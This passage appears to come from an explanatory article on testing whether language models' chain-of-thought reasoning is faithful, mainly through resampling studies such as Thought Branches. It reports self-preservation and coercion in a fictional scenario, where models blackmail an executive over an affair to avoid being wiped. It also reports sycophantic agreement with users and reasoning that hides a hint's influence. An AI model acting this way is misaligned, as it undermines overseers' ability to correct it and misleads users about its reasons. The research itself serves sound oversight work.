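4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its chain of thought, for example to state that the hint decided the answer. Allow up to ten attempts.
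5. Train the model towards chains of thought that led to correct predictions and away from those that did not, then repeat.

The training rewards accurate reporting, so the model may keep following bad hints. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, its chain of thought mentioned her opinion in passing and then argued that the offence was minor. After training, its chain of thought stated that the answer would normally be "yes" but that the model would adjust its response to her perspective.

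Before the training, the simulator recognised only 12% of the cases in which such a hint changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on a set of logic questions. Afterwards it recognised 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Simply asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective in a separate test with Qwen3-235B. The model's accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

For more general changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets in the main comparison, even this small gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. The difference from hints is understandable, because a model can report a hint's influence in one sentence, while a general question may have no single deciding fact to report. Nearly all the rewriting attempts for hints also succeeded.

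Hints against an answer, such as a label marking an option as incorrect, were also difficult. Qwen3-235B's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines missed cases and false alarms, improved from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on hints and training on general changes. A bank that trained its model to report hints could therefore not assume that the model had also become better at explaining how income or debts affect its decisions.

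## Resampling a model's reasoning to test its stated reasons

A language model that writes a chain of thought before answering often gives reasons in it. For example, a bank's model might write "her debts are too high" and then refuse the applicant. The debts may have caused the refusal, or the model might have refused her anyway. A self-generated counterfactual proposes a change to the application, but one can also keep the application the same, delete the sentence about debts from the reasoning, let the model continue from that point many times, and count the refusals.

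In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study a model's decision to blackmail someone. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a fictional company's emails. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex in seven minutes and that Kyle Johnson, the only person who can stop this, is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe, and its chain of thought may include sentences like "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether such sentences contribute to the blackmail.

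They adapted the scenario from a June 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, in which several models resorted to blackmail. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that they had not seen the same behaviour in real use.

### Continuing without the sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had developed the method on maths problems. To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, they do the following:

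1. Keep the text before $S$ and let the model write the rest 100 times. The continuations differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. Discard the continuations whose first sentence means about the same as $S$.
3. Keep the text up to and including $S$, and again let the model write the rest 100 times.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs with and without $S$.

If $P(a)$ is the share of runs without $S$ that end in outcome $a$, and $Q(a)$ the share with $S$, the importance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

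$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

which is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical.

Suppose the only outcomes are blackmail and no blackmail. If 58% of runs end in blackmail without the sentence and 60% with it, the importance is

$$0.58\ln\frac{0.58}{0.60}+0.42\ln\frac{0.42}{0.40}\approx 0.0008.$$

If the figures are 20% and 60%, the score is about 0.33. The second gap is 20 times as wide as the first, but the score is about 400 times as high, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap.

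The score doesn't show whether a sentence raises or lowers the blackmail rate. A sentence that lowers it from 95% to 60% also gets about 0.33. A later application of the method, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), instead uses the change in accuracy, which shows whether a sentence led the model towards a user's wrong suggestion or away from it.

One of the maths problems asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Its 13th sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the sentence's effect because the model had not yet done the conversion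 when it was interrupted.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains of thought and found that sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than calculations. This is plausible because a model that has already written a plan to convert a number will usually redo the calculation if someone deletes it.

### Ideas that come back

A deleted idea can return in the same way. If the model writes "I must prevent the wipe" three sentences after the deleted line about survival, the run "without" the idea contains it after all. Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing it:

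1. Regenerate the text from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence most similar in meaning to the one removed.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, count one more round, go to that sentence and regenerate from there. Otherwise stop.

The idea's *resilience* is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculate importance, using only runs in which the idea stays absent to the end as the "without" condition. This prevents a resilient idea from looking unimportant just because the model soon repeated it.

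The threshold is the median similarity in the data, so whether two sentences count as the same idea depends on the other sentences in the data. A stricter threshold would treat paraphrases as new ideas, and a looser one would remove sentences that only share a subject. Resilience may also depend on position, since an idea near the end of a chain of thought has fewer chances to return.

### Did self-preservation drive the blackmail?

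Macar and colleagues tested four publicly available reasoning models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the continuations into six outcomes, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

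In all four models, self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points at a blackmail rate near 60%. Planning sentences, such as one proposing to email Johnson about his affair, scored higher. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also hardly changed the blackmail rate.

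Planning scores higher than self-preservation partly because of how the measure works. If the model can't write anything like "I will threaten to expose the affair" in its reasoning, it is much less likely to make the threat. A sentence about survival has no such connection to the threat, so the low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for planning.

The low score still needs careful interpretation, because chance alone produces positive scores. If a sentence had no effect, 100 runs in each condition would still give an average score of about 0.01 for two possible outcomes and up to 0.05 for six. The reported scores are lower than that, so Macar and colleagues probably pooled many runs, or the outcome was often nearly certain with or without the sentence. If it was nearly certain, hardly any sentence could have scored high at those points.

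Noise might also explain an odd result. When Macar and colleagues removed each sentence only once, all categories had roughly equal importance, and self-preservation stood out only after they removed the idea completely. Complete removal should have at least as large an effect as partial removal. But if noise dominated the scores from single removals, it could have raised them all to a similar level.

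The analysis used only chains of thought that ended in blackmail. This selection should favour sentences that promote blackmail, so the low scores for self-preservation are more convincing. But it leaves out the runs in which the model accepted the wipe or only made a professional appeal, which could show whether self-preservation sentences are less common when the model does not resort to blackmail.

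The more serious problem is that deleting a sentence about survival does not remove the model's reason for writing it. The prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". A model could act to avoid being wiped without saying so, much as a credit model can ignore payslip income if it has the same figure from a tax return. Testing the motive itself would require changing the prompt, for example by removing the planned wipe.

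*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions a test of this kind in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 produced coercive messages even without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy. Self-preservation therefore seems unnecessary for coercion in at least some models, but it could still make coercion more likely. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) treats such scenarios as a conflict between keeping an assigned goal and avoiding harm. On that view, survival might matter only as a means to the goal.

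The abstract of the conference version of *Thought Branches* concludes that self-preservation sentences "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail". The paper's discussion is more cautious, calling this a null finding that does not settle whether self-preservation is occurring in the models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that *writing* these sentences made little difference to blackmail.

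### Adding a sentence

One can also test a stated reason by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Earlier researchers usually wrote the sentence themselves. Macar and colleagues suspected that this underestimates the effect of reasoning, because a model may ignore or correct text it would not have written at that point.

The researchers inserted sentences expressing, for instance, doubt or ethical concern at the five most important positions in each chain of thought. Some were handwritten, while others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. The researchers compared these with sentences the model produced at the same positions, which they obtained by sampling many continuations and keeping those with the desired meaning. Only these sampled sentences had a substantial effect on blackmail, in some cases eliminating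 it. The others had effects close to zero.

They also checked what happened immediately after each insertion, in the blackmail test and in maths problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
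| Sampled at that position | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. These figures do not fit the explanation very well. Handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan in the blackmail test almost as often as sampled ones, so the model was not simply ignoring them. The new plan may still have led to blackmail, or the model may have returned to the old plan later. In maths, handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect.

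The sampled sentences may also have differed in meaning from the handwritten ones. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a sampled one was "However, that's speculative", which directly followed a speculative plan and clearly referred to it. The larger effect of the sampled sentences could come from more relevant objections as well as more natural wording.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of inserted text depends on the task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added a handwritten sentence naming a different move as correct, then made the agent choose immediately. This shifted the agent's choice, though less when it was already confident. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), final answers mostly survived inserted text, but random text often made the remaining reasoning over 50% longer.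 The models seem to have used the extra text to recover.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a chain of thought and made the model continue from there. The written steps constrained the continuation more when the task was hard for the model. A reasoning model trained from DeepSeek-R1 carried fewer of the errors forward. A stated reason could therefore affect a model's decision in a difficult credit case even if it would not affect the same model's decision in an easy one.

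### Moving hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint

A model can also leave out a reason that influenced it. Macar and colleagues studied this by adding hints toward wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

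They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain of thought, and had it complete the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This resembles activation patching, except that they moved text instead of the network's internal values.

The model gave the hinted answer more often when it received more of the hinted reasoning. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence deciding the answer. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They also found that the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

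The experiment shows that the written reasoning alone can bias the answer. If the hint had acted only when the model chose its final answer, the reasoning would not have led a model without the hint to the same answer. The gradual rise in the hinted answer's probability is weaker evidence that the hint constantly nudged the reasoning. Any chain of thought that ends in an answer has to make that answer more likely along the way, with or without a hint. The model gave the hinted answer in about 30% of runs without the hint, so reasoning from those runs would have been a useful comparison.

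A 2026 blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, reports something close to this comparison. Two smaller models, a 1.5B model from the same family and Qwen3-1.7B from another, received reasoning from the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the reasoning had followed a hint to the wrong answer, and some had reached the right answer without a hint. The table shows how often each small model gave the answer the reasoning led to.

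| Model | Reasoning | Before | After all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Hinted, wrong | 30% | 93% |
| 1.5B | No hint, right | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No hint, right | 36% | 84% |

The effect therefore carries over to other models, but they follow correct reasoning about as readily as biased reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B did not follow the hinted reasoning on seven questions, usually where it already favoured the right answer. On six others it did not follow the *correct* reasoning because it favoured the wrong answer, so it was not detecting bias. The post also reports that the original data contained duplicates and only 38 distinct questions.

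Hint tests are also rather narrow. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that they plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour, while an ordinary decision can depend on many things nobody thought to test.

### Reasons for rejecting a job candidate

Macar and colleagues also looked at a decision more like the bank's. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, using eight résumés on which its answer varied from run to run. Each résumé appeared with names typical of Black or White women or men. The researchers grouped similar sentences from the model's reasoning and measured how much a sentence from each group changed the chance of a "yes".

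The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 points, perhaps because an interview is a smaller commitment than a job offer. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Other effects were small and inconsistent. Macar and colleagues report that describing the candidate as overqualified made a "no" more likely, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview for four of the eight résumés.

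Resampling also shows why correlation is a poor test of a stated reason. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. The paper also reports a regression without resampling that attributed 77.5% of the difference between Black women and White men to which sentences appeared in the reasoning, but some of those sentences may only have expressed a decision the model had already reached.

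### Decisions made before the reasoning

A model may also reach its decision before it writes anything. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal values of Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, could often predict its answer before the reasoning began. Changing those values changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented false facts to support the new one. If the blackmail models worked like this, deleting a sentence about survival from their reasoning would not change the decision, even if a drive to survive had caused it.

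Macar and colleagues reply that a model often has to write down its goals and conclusions when a problem is too complex to solve in one pass through the network. This argument is reasonable for long chains of thought about complicated situations, but they did not test it in their experiments. They also did not examine the four models' internal values. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

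Checks of resampling against the model's internal workings are limited. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed only weakly with the resampling scores (average rank correlation 0.20). *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the attention test on two other models and compared the links it found with the logical links between steps. The attention test predicted the logical links no better than choosing the most recent steps did. This is evidence against using the attention test to map an argument, but it does not test the resampling scores.

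*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that resampling also takes a lot of computation, and proposes an alternative that needs less. The maths solutions averaged 144 sentences. If the average continuation is half as long as a complete solution, generating 100 for each sentence of one solution takes as much writing as 7,200 complete solutions. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend resampling for later analysis, not for monitoring a model as it works.

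Even with unlimited computing power, the method works only when outcomes vary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that a strong model may reach the right answer from any step of its reasoning, so no single step looks necessary. Similarly, if the bank's model refused an applicant in every run, each sentence would score zero, including the one about her debts. To find out whether her debts mattered, the bank would have to lower them in the application and run the model again.
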